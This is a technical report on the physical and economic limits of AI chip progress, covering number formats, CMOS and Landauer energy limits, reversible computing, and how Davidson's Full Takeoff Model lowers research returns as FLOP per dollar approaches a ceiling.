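| 16-bit matrix speed, trillion FLOP per second | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 times |
| 8-bit matrix speed, trillion FLOP per second | 5,000 | 20,100 | 4 times |
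| 64-bit speed, trillion FLOP per second | 79 | 5 | one-sixteenth |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8 | 23.3 | 2.9 times |
| Power | 1,400 W | over 2,000 W (estimate) | over 1.4 times |

The doubling of 16-bit speed comes mostly from having 1.7 times as many transistors. Speed per transistor rose by only about 16 percent. A mixed chip gains 15 percent in density from N3E to N2, which accounts for about a quarter of the increase in transistors on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from using more silicon, or from a newer process for the parts of the package that don't compute.

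NVIDIA relied more on density. Its B300 has 208 billion transistors on two dies, made on a 4 nm process that is a refinement of 5 nm. Rubin also uses two dies but has 1.6 times as many transistors, which matches the gain in logic density from N5 to N3E. Later nodes bring much smaller gains, so NVIDIA probably can't repeat the increase soon without using more silicon.

Joining several dies in one package gets around the limit on how much area one exposure can print. NVIDIA had put two dies on one board by 2014, but they communicated through a relatively slow switch. Since 2024 it has connected pairs of dies directly with a fast link, and software can treat each pair as a single GPU. Smaller dies also waste less silicon, since a defect spoils a smaller piece.

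AMD goes further by stacking dies, bonding eight compute dies in the MI455X to two that handle memory and cache, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*. Vertical connections can be shorter and more numerous than connections between neighbouring dies, so moving data takes less time and energy. Manufacturers could in theory keep adding layers, but each layer costs money and produces heat that has to escape through or around the others, so a stack of arithmetic units gets hotter as it gets taller. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Veedrac that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works without much overhead for wiring and power.

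Higher power consumption has made a smaller contribution. For the fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year, rated power rose by 8.6 percent a year and 16-bit speed by 69 percent, so power accounts for about a sixth of the growth. Rated power rose from 171 W in 2007 to 1,100 W in 2025. Companies can raise power again, as AMD has just done, but every increase needs better cooling and a larger electricity supply, and doesn't improve FLOP/J.

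### Matrix units, memory and links

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. A general-purpose core fetches an instruction and its data for each small piece of that work. A matrix unit does many multiplications under one instruction and uses each number several times. NVIDIA's first version, in 2017, multiplied two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers because each number is used four times. For two n×n matrices, the unit does n^3 multiplications with 2n^2 inputs, so a larger unit fetches less data per multiplication.

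Later versions handle larger matrices, but the benefit shrinks once most of the energy and chip area goes to arithmetic. The move from general-purpose to specialised circuits can happen only once. Designers have also freed space by removing what AI developers don't need. AMD cut 64-bit speed by a factor of 16 in its newest chip, and Del Sozzo and colleagues report that NVIDIA drastically reduced the number of 64-bit cores in the B300. Further cuts to 64-bit hardware would gain little.

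Support for sparse matrices is another gain that designers can't repeat in the same way. If at least two in every four numbers are zero, the chip can skip half the multiplications and double its peak speed. AI developers benefit only if they can set that many numbers to zero without making the model worse.

Faster arithmetic is useful only if data arrives quickly enough. In the fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year, memory bandwidth grew by about 30 percent a year, less than half the growth rate of 16-bit speed. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips close to the processor, has narrowed the gap but not closed it. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X a rare case in which bandwidth grew faster than computation. This is true for 16-bit arithmetic, where the number of operations per byte of bandwidth fell from about 310 to 220, but not for 8-bit arithmetic, where it rose from about 630 to 860.

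Links between chips also matter, because the largest AI models don't fit on one GPU. NVIDIA connects 72 Rubin GPUs to work as a single accelerator, but each GPU can exchange only 3 terabytes a second with the others, while it can read 19 from its own memory. The MI455X has over four times the total link bandwidth of its predecessor.

Better memory and links don't raise peak speed, but they help software use more of it. In *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, Shafiq and Biewer (2026) put typical use at 35 to 50 percent of peak speed for well-optimised AI workloads and as low as 10 to 20 percent for others. A workload at 40 percent could therefore run at most 2.5 times as fast by using the same arithmetic units more fully. After that, better memory and links will help only if arithmetic also gets faster or the workload needs more data.

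### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that gives its digits. The standard 32-bit format uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. A 4-bit format may have 2 bits for the exponent and 1 for the fraction. It can represent at most 16 different values, so chips apply a shared scaling factor to small groups of numbers to cover a wider range.

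Shorter numbers take much less work to multiply. A chip multiplies two fractions much as people do long multiplication, combining each digit of one with each digit of the other. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, counting one that the chip doesn't need to store, so a multiplication combines 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of digits. The 16-bit format has 11 significant digits, which makes 121 pairs, and the 4-bit format has only four pairs. Shorter numbers also use proportionally less memory and bandwidth.

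Rubin shows how much this can add to a chip's advertised speed:

| Number format | Trillion FLOP per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose cores | 130 | – |
| TF32, matrix units | 2,000 | 15 times |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 4,000 | 2 times |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 17,500 | 4.4 times |
| 4-bit, matrix units | 35,000 | 2 times |
| 4-bit with sparse matrices | 50,000 | 1.4 times |

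On the same chip, 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity is 269 times as fast as the arithmetic in the first row. If speed doubled each time the number of bits halved, going from 32 to 4 bits would explain a factor of eight. The remaining factor of about 34 comes mostly from the matrix units and from how much of the chip NVIDIA gives to each format. For instance, going from 16 to 8 bits raises speed 4.4-fold, well above twofold, because the designers favoured the 8-bit format.

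Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. If each halving doubled speed, the two together would increase it at most fourfold. A 2-bit number can take only four values and a 1-bit number only two, so developers may not be able to use them widely without making their models worse. Simplifying the multiplier further would save little, since it already combines only four pairs of digits. Most of the remaining work is adding up the results and moving data, which shorter formats reduce less.

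The claim about AI chips known as "Huang's law", after NVIDIA's chief executive, combines all these changes into one trend. In 2024 NVIDIA reported a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic to 20,000 trillion in 4-bit with sparse matrices. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four, sparsity for two and the second die for another two. That leaves a factor of about 66 for better transistors, matrix units, extra power and everything else. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling, and they object to using the combined trend for forecasts.

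### What happens to r when one source runs out

If performance is the product of several factors, such as transistor density, speed per transistor and the gain from shorter formats, the doublings from each factor add up. The total r is then the sum of the doublings that each factor supplies per doubling of cumulative research:

r = r(density) + r(design) + r(formats) + ...

This helps explain how r for chip density could be only 1.0 to 1.6 at recent nodes while r for FLOP/$ was about 7 between 2023 and 2025. Suppose a doubling of research brings one doubling from density, two from design and two from shorter formats, for an r of 5. If shorter formats stop bringing gains and nothing replaces them, r drops to 3. If the same researchers can get two doublings from better packaging instead, r stays at 5, and total performance alone doesn't reveal that one source has run out. A steady r is therefore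 weak evidence that much room for improvement remains.

The factors aren't fully independent, though. Designers had room for matrix units partly because density kept rising. If density stopped rising, they could add more arithmetic only by removing something else or using more silicon, so r for design would probably fall too. Density could therefore matter more than its small term in the sum suggests.

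By a rough calculation, the sources of progress with clear limits could run out soon. Going from 4 bits to 1 would supply two doublings, and raising the use of peak speed from 40 to 100 percent would supply another 1.3. NVIDIA's 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, so at that pace these 3.3 doublings would replace less than five years of progress, and developers are unlikely to get all of them.

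The list of sources of hardware progress may be incomplete. Shafiq and Biewer recommend treating this progress as a series of innovations that each remove a bottleneck, and point to designs very different from GPUs. One is a Groq chip that keeps all its memory on the same silicon as its processors and can move 150 terabytes of data a second, about eight times Rubin's memory bandwidth. But on-chip memory is expensive and takes up a lot of space, so running a large model requires many of these chips and fast links between them.

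## Energy per operation: the CMOS limit and Landauer's limit

Every operation on a chip turns some electrical energy into heat, which limits FLOP/J. The best available estimate for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present processors, is that efficiency could improve roughly 100-fold over 2026 chips. Landauer's limit would allow an improvement by a factor of millions, but ordinary logic circuits probably can't get close to it. AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so neither limit determines what computation will cost.

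### Switching transistors and charging wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add up the two main ways in which a chip loses energy when it does one 4-bit operation:

E = Q · N + C · L · N · V^2

In the first term, Q is the energy lost when a transistor switches and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy lost in wires. Each switch charges a wire of length L to a voltage V, and discharging the wire turns the stored energy into heat. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, which determines how much charge it takes to reach that voltage (in earlier equations, C was cumulative research).

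| Quantity | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10^−11 F/m | 2 × 10^−10 F/m |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for Q runs from about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. Below that, random thermal motion would flip transistors too often.

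Ho and colleagues estimate N starting from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch in any one operation. Real chips also need control circuits. The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip when they wrote, has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. Their upper value for N, 3,000, allows for this overhead.

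Wire capacitance has stayed near 2 × 10^−10 F/m since at least 2007, so the optimistic value assumes a tenfold reduction that isn't in the industry's roadmap. Wire length is about 240 nm per transistor today, or five times the spacing between neighbouring gates. The pessimistic value for wire length is five times the gate spacing that the roadmap forecasts for 2037, and the optimistic value is five times the width of a 2.5 nm transistor.

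The voltage range is a compromise. In theory a transistor could work at 0.036 V, but it would carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved. Other studies put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 V and the lowest practical one at 0.5 V.

The model omits leakage, which looks negligible for modern transistors. An H100 would leak about 520 W if it were built from older, flat transistors, but about 0.01 W with fin-shaped ones.

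Ho and colleagues draw random values from these ranges, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as the work of multiplication does, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit operations. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so the estimated limit is 207 times higher. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Ho and colleagues therefore give the headroom as 50- to 1,000-fold in their summary of the paper.

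With every quantity at the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 J per operation, so the estimate depends on improving both. Wire energy grows with the square of the voltage. If the voltage stayed at 0.6 V and everything else improved as assumed, the ceiling would be 3.6 times lower. If wires also stayed at 190 nm, the ceiling would be about 12 times lower, and the H100's headroom would shrink from 207-fold to perhaps 17-fold. Voltage has barely fallen since Dennard scaling ended, which is a serious reason to suspect the central estimate is too high.

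The estimate is also optimistic about memory. The model mostly counts the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, but fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 J, about as much energy as 33 of today's 16-bit operations. A chip at the modelled limit could spend most of its energy on memory unless it reused each number many times.

The published ranges also appear to contain an error. The optimistic wire values in the table imply 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule, but the paper lists 1.3 × 10^18. This shouldn't affect the central estimate, which comes from the simulation.

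### How much of the headroom is gone by 2026

AMD's MI455X does 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws an estimated 2,000 W or more, so it does at most 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule. That is up to 1.8 times the H100's efficiency and leaves room for a further improvement of about 117 times. On a logarithmic scale, chips have used roughly a tenth of the headroom that Ho and colleagues found.

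Progress looks much faster in 8-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI455X is about 117 times below the 8-bit version of the ceiling, while the MI355X, released a year earlier, was about 330 times below it. AMD achieved this partly by giving 8-bit arithmetic a larger share of the chip, which it can't keep doing. There seems to be more room for improvement at 4 bits, the format Ho and colleagues used for their estimate. If NVIDIA's Rubin also draws 2,000 W, it does 1.75 × 10^13 operations per joule at 4 bits, about 270 times below the ceiling.

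A factor of 117 is 6.9 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, and at that pace CMOS would reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s. Better manufacturing alone would take much longer. TSMC's recent nodes each cut power by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, so a 117-fold improvement would take 13 to 17 such steps, or more than 30 years at one step every two and a half years. Cumulative research, growing at 5.4 percent a year, would rise six- to tenfold in that time.

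A larger manufacturing step may be coming. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM has stacked transistors vertically in a test chip that is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than its 2 nm chip from 2021. IBM thinks the technology could reach the market within five years. About nine successive gains of 70 percent would use up the remaining factor of 117.

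If the central estimate is right, r for FLOP/J has to reach zero within CMOS by the end of those 6.9 doublings.

### Landauer's limit

A logic gate erases information when its output doesn't determine its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information this way must produce heat.

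DeBenedictis (2004), in *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game*, gives a short version of the argument. The entropy of a physical system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose that a memory cell holds an unknown bit and the material around it could be in any of W states. The whole system then has 2W possible states. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only W. The entropy associated with the bit has fallen by

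k ln(2W) − k ln(W) = k ln 2

Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the erasure removes. At temperature T, the erasure must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, or about 27°C, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 J. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, which Forethought rounds to 3 × 10^20.

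Cooling the chip doesn't get around Landauer's limit. At 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit takes 1/71 as much energy as at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to room temperature, which cancels the saving, and real refrigerators need more.

Experiments with a single bit can get near Landauer's limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconducting film at 4.2 K. An oscillating force pushed the vortex back and forth between two positions, using as little as four times kT ln 2 of energy per cycle. The experiment measured steady oscillation rather than erasure, so their claim that erasing the bit would take less than ten times the limit relies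 on numerical analysis.

In this experiment, raising the frequency from 300 to 100,000 cycles per second increased the device's work per cycle about tenfold. An H100 runs far faster, at 1.8 billion cycles per second. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, adds that refrigeration takes away much of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

### What ten erasures per operation assumes

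To convert erasures into FLOP/J, Forethought considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which erases eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps and gets 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. It puts chips in 2025 at about 10^13, so the headroom is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought describes this work as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

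The figure for 2025 was slightly too high. AMD's 2025 chip did 3.6 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, and the MI455X reached about 10^13 only in 2026. Correcting this changes the headroom by less than half an order of magnitude.

The assumption of ten erasures is much more questionable. It counts the bits lost by the operation as a whole, but in an ordinary circuit each gate also overwrites its previous output. Ho and colleagues' most economical 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. An 8-bit one would switch about 120 by the same reasoning, and if each switch discards a bit, the circuit erases 12 times as many bits as Forethought assumes. To get down to ten, it would have to undo its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them. Forethought offers its number as a rough limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip would probably need reversible circuits inside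 its multipliers to reach it.

One could also argue for fewer than ten, because neural networks mostly add products to running totals. If the chip still holds both factors, it can subtract the product again, so the addition loses only the information that rounding discards. But exploiting this requires reversible circuits too.

Errors matter even more. A gate that runs on little more than kT ln 2 can't reliably tell a signal from thermal noise. DeBenedictis calculates how often noise would flip a gate:

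| Signal energy | Chance of error per gate operation |
|---|---|
| 10 kT | 4 in a million |
| 40 kT | 2 in 10^19 |
| 100 kT | 1 in 10^45 |

He considers a supercomputer that does 10^20 operations per second for ten years and must never make a mistake. This requires a chance of error below about 1 in 7 × 10^32. He allows 100 kT per gate, which meets that requirement with a margin.

AI developers may not need such a high standard. At 40 kT, a chip with the MI455X's 8-bit speed and 120 switches per operation would make a mistake roughly every two seconds, which a neural network might well tolerate. But accepting those errors cuts energy by only a factor of 2.5, and the error rate rises steeply below 40 kT.

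With 120 switches at 100 kT each, an 8-bit operation takes 5 × 10^−17 J. DeBenedictis's estimate for 64-bit arithmetic, 20,000 gate operations at 100 kT each, gives a similar result when scaled down to 8 bits.

| Basis of the estimate | 8-bit FLOP/J | Headroom over 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| CMOS model, central estimate | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold |
| DeBenedictis, scaled to 8 bits, no wires | 8 × 10^15 | 800-fold |
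| 120 switches at 100 kT, no wires | 2 × 10^16 | 2,000-fold |
| Forethought, ten erasures at kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000-fold |

A successor to CMOS that still erased information at every gate would therefore have only about three orders of magnitude of headroom, even if its wires used no energy. The other three and a half orders in Forethought's figure depend on reversible circuits or on gates that work reliably with much less energy. Landauer's limit is therefore a poor guide to how far research on conventional logic could go, though it remains valid as an upper bound.

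If r stayed at 5.2, the difference would matter less for research budgets than its size suggests. A 2,000-fold gain would take about a fourfold increase in cumulative research, and a three-million-fold gain about an 18-fold increase. But there is little reason to expect r to stay the same when the technology changes.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that never lost any could in principle go below it. One building block for such a computer is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. Applying the gate again restores the original state. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two.

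A long computation built from such gates would fill its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates avoid. Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. As Works in Progress describes his scheme, the computer runs forward to the answer, copies the answer into spare memory, and then runs backward to its initial state. Running backward clears the intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them, so nothing has to be erased. The scheme takes roughly twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results until they are undone.

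Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits can recover it. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains how adiabatic circuits do this. An ordinary circuit connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage and loses ½CV^2 as heat on each transition, however slowly its inputs change (C is now the capacitance of the whole wire). An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t. If the wire's path has resistance R, the loss is

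E = (RC/t) · CV^2

A circuit that charges over a time t of 20RC loses a tenth as much energy as an ordinary one. Taking ten times longer cuts the loss by another factor of ten. When the voltage comes down again, the charge flows back into the power supply. Real circuits can't keep saving energy by charging more slowly, because the energy lost to transistor leakage grows with t.

Thornton also explains why reversible logic could be useful long before chips approach Landauer's limit. CMOS switching uses about a million times kT ln 2, so the heat from erasure itself is irrelevant today. But an adiabatic circuit can return its charge only along a path that depends on the information it still holds. If it has lost that information, it has to dump the charge and loses about as much energy as an ordinary circuit.

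### Reversible chips so far

People have tried to build reversible circuits for decades, with modest results. DeBenedictis's 2004 report mentions a reversible 8-bit multiplier that recovered about 75 percent of its energy. Recovering that share cuts the energy loss to a quarter at best, however few bits the circuit erases.

The most prominent current effort is at Vaire, a London start-up founded in 2021. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company expected its technology to halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim nobody had independently verified. In a later test, Vaire's Ice River chip used only about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is similar to the saving TSMC gets from one new process node.

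But Ice River is a very simple chip. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the circuit that recycles energy and kept the logic to shift registers and adders, on an old 22 nm process. A Vaire scientist quoted in Science News calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same silicon. The achievement is getting both to work together, and the 30 percent figure is a poor guide to what a mature design could save.

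FirstPrinciples cites much higher theoretical gains, of up to 4,000-fold, and says Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. The company needs investors, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. In April 2026, Peddie still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

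In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a design complex enough to sell. He blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles. As much energy flows in and out of a reversible chip as through an ordinary one, so the coils have to take in and return nearly all of it on every cycle. A coil with a quality factor of 60 loses about a tenth of its stored energy each cycle.

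His remedy is a superconducting inductor that stores more energy in less space. He calculates that one layer of these inductors would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, where the hardware is already kept cold, but that a chip like NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers. Even by the estimates of someone promoting the technology, AI accelerators are among the hardest chips to convert.

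There is little basis for estimating a ceiling on FLOP/J for other successors to CMOS. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports a design from Extropic and MIT that uses thermal noise as part of the computation, with claimed energy savings of up to 10,000-fold on certain AI tasks. The evidence comes from simulations, and savings on particular tasks don't imply a ceiling.

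### From joules to dollars

Ho and colleagues compare the purchase price of a chip with the cost of running it. An H100 cost about $30,000 in August 2023. Running it at 700 W for five years takes about 30,700 kilowatt-hours, which cost $3,070 at ten cents each. At full speed, the chip would do 1.6 × 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision in that time.

| What the dollar pays for | 16-bit FLOP per dollar |
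|---|---|
| Buying an H100 | 5 × 10^18 |
| Electricity for an H100 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Electricity at the central CMOS limit | 10^22 |

The last row gives the maximum FLOP/$ for CMOS at that electricity price. The purchase cost per operation would have to fall about 2,000-fold from the H100's level to match the electricity cost at the limit.

Until then, improving energy efficiency does little to raise FLOP/$. If an H100 used 207 times less energy at the same price and speed, its five-year cost would fall from about $33,100 to $30,000, and FLOP/$ would rise by 10 percent. If the chip were free but used the same amount of electricity, FLOP/$ would rise almost elevenfold. Electricity matters even less over the two-year useful life in Davidson's data, when it costs about 4 percent of the purchase price.

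High profit margins on chips make electricity a smaller share of the total cost of computing. At NVIDIA's recent gross margin of 75 percent, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to produce, and five years of electricity costs two-fifths as much. If competition pushed chip prices toward production costs, the energy ceiling would constrain FLOP/$ much sooner.

Some ways of saving energy also make computation more expensive. Thornton estimates that adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one. Suppose a version of the H100 used a tenth of the energy per operation but ran at a tenth of the speed, for the same price. Matching one ordinary H100 would take ten of these chips, which would cost $300,000 and save about $2,800 of electricity. They would save money overall only if each chip cost less than about $300. Low-voltage CMOS has a milder form of the same problem, because transistors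 carry less current at low voltage and so switch more slowly. Part of the 207-fold headroom in FLOP/J may therefore be too expensive to use.

When a data centre can't get more electricity at any reasonable price, it can do more operations per second only if FLOP/J rises. With a fixed supply of 100 MW, H100s could do at most about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second. Ho and colleagues imagine a training run that uses as much energy in a year as the world consumed in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 J. At the central estimate of the CMOS limit, it could do about 10^35 operations, roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The energy would cost about $14 trillion at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

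## How the Full Takeoff Model makes returns fall to zero

A forecast that includes a physical limit needs an assumption about how progress slows as it nears that limit. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a 2023 simulation of AI progress, lowers r, the returns to chip research, toward zero as FLOP/$ approaches a ceiling. By a rough calculation, the ceiling makes little difference in the first few years after spending on chip research rises. It makes a large difference once AI systems do most of the research, because they could quickly use up the remaining room for improvement.

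### What the simulation computes

Davidson wants to know how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calls this period takeoff. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

AI's capabilities depend on effective compute, which is the product of software efficiency, FLOP/$ and spending on the largest training run. In Davidson's central scenario, AI can do 20 percent of tasks once a training run is equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all tasks at 10^36. Effective compute must therefore rise 10,000-fold during takeoff.

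The simulation advances in short steps. At each step, it calculates effective compute and uses that to work out the share of tasks AI can automate. It then calculates how much software and chips improve, and how much spending grows, before the next step. More automation speeds up research, which produces better chips and software, which allow more automation.

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three equations do most of the work, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, equipment and the computation available for running AI systems. They are CES (constant elasticity of substitution) functions, in which extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. For two equally important groups of tasks, the function is:

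Y = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the work done on the first and second groups of tasks, and Y is total output. Suppose all three start at 1. When AI automates the first group, the people who did those tasks move to the second, so y rises to 2. If AI does at least as much work on the first group as people now do on the second, output at least doubles. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ, output approaches 8 as x grows without limit, because the x term in the equation vanishes and the human tasks limit output. Automating half of all tasks therefore raises output between two- and eightfold.

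The same reasoning applies to research, though Davidson assumes that a shortage of equipment limits research less than it limits the production of goods. He guesses that unlimited AGI working with today's equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

With the model's central values, takeoff lasts about five years. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch AI programmed the simulation and ran it 10,000 times with different values. In the results Open Philanthropy published, the median takeoff is 2.9 years, and 80 percent last between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

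### From spending to better chips

The hardware part of the FTM takes the research that people fund each year and multiplies it by the effect of AI automation, so doubling both makes the total four times as large. The simulation adds this total to cumulative research, and FLOP/$ then grows at r times the growth rate of cumulative research.

Davidson assumes that annual spending on chip research grows by about 4 percent a year until AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. At that point, governments and investors "wake up" to the value of AI, and spending starts to grow by 17 percent a year. (These are continuous growth rates, as in earlier sections.)

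The 17 percent is a guess based on other rapid expansions of research. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that US defence research grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. He thinks the chip industry could double its research staff every three or four years by recruiting from finance, physics and materials science. He would be surprised by growth below 8 percent or above 35 percent.

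If cumulative research grew by 17 percent a year and r stayed at 5.2, FLOP/$ would grow by 88 percent a year, doubling about every nine months. Davidson says chips could eventually improve at this rate. But cumulative research takes a long time to reach 17 percent annual growth, and by then r will have fallen.

### How far r falls

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the rule for r as returns that "diminish increasingly steeply" as chips improve. Cotra's earlier projections also had a maximum, but FLOP/$ doubled every 2.5 years until it got close, regardless of research spending. In the FTM, more research makes chips reach their limit sooner.

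Davidson's description fits more than one formula. The simplest makes r proportional to the distance left to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. The example below uses this formula as an illustration, not as the simulation's own rule:

r = 5.2 × (1 − ln A / ln H)

A is FLOP/$ as a multiple of its starting value, and H is the headroom at the start. If s is the share of the logarithmic distance still left and C is cumulative research as a multiple of its starting value, the growth equation gives:

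C = s^(−ln H / 5.2)

With a headroom of 200, the exponent is very close to −1, so cumulative research has about doubled when half the distance to the limit is left, and has risen about tenfold when a tenth is left.

| Headroom | Distance covered | Gain in FLOP/$ | Rise in cumulative research, r falling | Rise in cumulative research, r constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 14-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
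| 200 | 90% | 118-fold | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 200 | 99% | 190-fold | 109-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 3 million | 50% | 1,800-fold | 7.4-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 3 million | 90% | 710,000-fold | 760-fold | 13-fold |
| 3 million | 99% | 2.7 million-fold | 570,000-fold | 17-fold |

The two headrooms are the previous section's estimates for CMOS and for Landauer's limit. Those estimates are for energy efficiency, but the example applies them to FLOP/$ for lack of a better figure. The headroom for FLOP/$ could be larger or smaller, since it also depends on the prices of chips and electricity.

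The fall in r has little effect at first. With a headroom of 200, a 14-fold gain takes a doubling of cumulative research, instead of the 1.7-fold increase it would take if r stayed constant. Gains near the ceiling take far more research. Going from a 118-fold to a 190-fold gain makes chips only 1.6 times better, but takes another tenfold increase in cumulative research. If cumulative research grew 5 percent a year, that would take 47 years. Companies would probably give up on CMOS well before then, so progress would in effect stop short of the ceiling.

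The choice of formula can matter as much as the ceiling. Suppose r is instead proportional to the distance left on an ordinary scale:

r = 5.2 × (1 − A / H)

On an ordinary scale, a 14-fold gain brings chips to only 7 percent of a 200-fold ceiling, so r is still 4.8, compared with 2.6 under the logarithmic formula. A 118-fold gain then takes a threefold increase in cumulative research instead of a tenfold one. Raising the headroom from 200 to 3 million in the logarithmic formula would have the same effect. If anything, the ordinary scale fits "increasingly steeply" better, because r falls by more with each doubling of FLOP/$, rather than by the same amount each time as it does on the logarithmic scale.

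### Why faster spending takes years to matter

If spending on chip research has grown by 5 percent a year for a long time, total past research equals 20 years of spending at the current level. If spending growth then jumps to 17 percent, the next year's research still adds only a little over 5 percent to the total. By this calculation, cumulative research takes about seven years to reach a growth rate of 10 percent a year. Open Philanthropy gives about eight years in its summary of the FTM.

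The table below combines this lag with the logarithmic formula for r. It leaves out research done by AI.

| Years after spending speeds up | Cumulative research | Its yearly growth | Yearly growth of FLOP/$, r constant | Headroom of 3 million | Headroom of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 8% | 44% | 39% | 31% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12% | 61% | 46% | 27% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 16% | 82% | 37% | 9% |

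With a headroom of 200, FLOP/$ never grows by much more than 31 percent a year, however long the extra spending lasts. By the time cumulative research is growing quickly, r has fallen too far for chips to benefit much. Even with a headroom of 3 million, growth peaks at about 46 percent. Under this formula, human investment alone would never produce the 88 percent that Davidson mentions, even if the limits of CMOS didn't matter.

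Davidson thinks the lag may make the FTM too conservative, because spending could jump when investors recognize AI's potential, rather than only growing faster. If annual spending doubled immediately, cumulative research would grow by 10 percent a year from the start, which would remove about seven years of lag. But he isn't sure the industry could use so much extra money productively.

### The limit on research spending

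Spending can't grow by 17 percent a year forever, so Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* caps it at 3 percent of gross world product, or about $2.5 trillion a year. Open Philanthropy's summary says the Full Takeoff Model caps it at 1 percent of global GDP.

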